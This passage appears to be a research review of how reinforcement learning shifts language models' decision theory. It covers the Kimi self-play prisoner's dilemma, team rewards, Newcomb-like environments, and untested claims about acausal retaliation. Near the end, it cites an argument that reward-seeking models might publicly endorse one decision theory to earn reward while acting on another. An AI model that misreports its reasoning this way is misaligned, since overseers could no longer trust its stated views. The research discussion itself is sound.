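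One commenter thought that training must be badly broken if it lowers the average reward. The experimenters replied that this is normal for standard RL when a model plays against itself. The trained model would do better than the original against the same opponent, but its opponent changes too. They compared this with a chess program whose win rate against itself falls because better players draw more often.

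Defecting doesn't prove that a model follows CDT. Other commenters thought FDT would probably defect in this set-up too. One possible reason is that training responds only to the difference between a response's grade and the group average, and that difference is 0 for everyone if all 16 responses make the same move. An LDT model that cared about this difference, rather than the points in the story, would gain nothing by having all its copies cooperate.

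EDT doesn't always recommend cooperation here either. The copies choose partly at random, so they can make different moves. If a model already knew that it cooperates exactly 70 per cent of the time, it would learn nothing new about its copy from its own choice, and EDT would recommend defecting. The model's answers to abstract questions are therefore better evidence of a shift towards CDT than its moves in the game.

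### Grading the team, or the whole model

Training would reinforce cooperation under a different grading rule, in which both players receive the pair's total. That total is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperating raises a player's reward by 1 whatever the other does. The experimenters think AI companies probably reward teams this way when they train several agents to work together.

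This wouldn't teach full cooperation in the prompts where a lone defector gets 10. In those prompts, the two players get 9 in total if one cooperates but only 2 if both do, so the best policy would be for each copy to cooperate about 56 per cent of the time. A model might struggle to do that reliably.

Team rewards also don't require acausal reasoning. A CDT agent that wants its team to do well would cooperate too, because its cooperation directly causes a better result. One commenter still expected such training to move models away from CDT, because models already associate cooperating in these games with EDT, FDT and UDT. Another replied that a model could simply learn to consider what its developer would want. No experiment has yet compared these possibilities.

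Another option is to select whole models. Suppose we make several slightly altered versions of a model and let each play against exact copies of itself. On the basic payoffs, a version that cooperates 80 per cent of the time averages 0.8, and one that cooperates 60 per cent of the time averages 0.6. If we keep the version with the higher average, cooperation spreads. A commenter compared this with competition between populations, in which the more cooperative populations could expand even if defectors were becoming more common within each one. The commenter asked which effect would be stronger, but nobody had a general answer.

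### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

The Kimi result agrees with earlier theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn the value of each action in environments that respond to their policies. It proves that such an agent can't settle on a policy unless the policy is "ratifiable", meaning that each action it takes is the best one, given that the agent follows that policy.

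One-boxing isn't ratifiable in Newcomb's problem. If an agent always takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box, and the agent would get more by taking both. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because taking both is still better when the opaque box is empty. Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that in some environments agents normally can't converge to it and so never settle on any policy.

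A commenter on the Kimi experiment gave a simple example. Let p be the probability that the model takes one box, and let its reward be 10p, minus 1 if it actually takes one box. Always taking one box earns 9, and always taking both earns 0. But p is the same for every response in a training group, so within the group the responses that take both boxes earn 1 more than those that take one. Training reinforces the responses that take both, so p falls and the average reward falls with it.

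The result depends on how the reward is calculated. Oesterheld (2019) considered agents that want a high score from an overseer, who scores an action by calculating its expected value. The agent's choice then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to judge the action. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an overseer who follows EDT would expect a one-boxer to be rich and so give it a high score. Even a CDT agent would then have a causal reason to take one box.

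*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) also studied environments that respond to an agent's policy. These environments can simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would do. The paper argues that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, so its performance can be used to measure self-reflection.

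It is less clear whether this kind of training affects what a model believes about decision theory. Alex Mallen argued on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that models that seek reward will probably behave like CDT agents, because training tends to reinforce defection more than cooperation. But he added that they needn't defend CDT in philosophical discussions, since they might expect a reward for endorsing EDT. Kimi's answers did shift towards CDT, at least when the training games were this simple.

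The most capable models currently show the opposite tendency in their answers. When the experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each picked FDT 100 times out of 100. Someone who helped develop DTBench suggested that AI companies haven't yet done much of the training that would push models towards CDT. Another commenter wanted a test of how models behave, since their answers might not match their actions.

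### Which claims about retaliation remain untested

The repeated games provide some evidence that agents withhold cooperation from defectors, and the programs that took advantage of forgiving opponents provide some evidence of exploitation. There is no experimental evidence that agents would accept a loss to punish those that ignore acausal deals, and none of these experiments gave policy-sensitive agents the option of doing so to a CDT agent. TatForTit did accept a loss to harm a rival, but it did so to improve its ranking.

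Nobody has tested whether such punishment would deter designers either. The entrants in 2013 chose their programs without seeing a field of programs set up to punish CDT players. To test deterrence, an organiser would have to publish the punishers' code first and see whether designers who had planned to submit CDT players changed their minds. The organiser would also have to let some designers submit CDT players anyway, to check that the punishers did punish them.

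The language-model experiments used two players, but joint retaliation requires at least three. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not study games in which two agents team up against a third, and leave them for future work. None of these studies compared a group of copies of one model with a group of different models, which could show whether near-copies share the burden of punishing more readily.

There is also no evidence that agents would punish others for their decision theory when it leads to the same behaviour as their own. Testing this would require opponents that make identical moves for visibly different reasons. Only thought experiments support the claim that LDT agents could hold out for $9.99 against any successor a CDT agent builds. Kimi learned to defect against its copies, but nobody had it design a successor and then tested how that successor bargained with an agent that had predicted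 the design.

Retaliation without any contact is the hardest case to test. An experimenter could test whether a model would give up resources to harm something that an unreachable CDT agent values, and whether it would still do so if it knew the agent wouldn't respond. The results would show whether some models are willing to punish this way, but not whether distant civilisations are.
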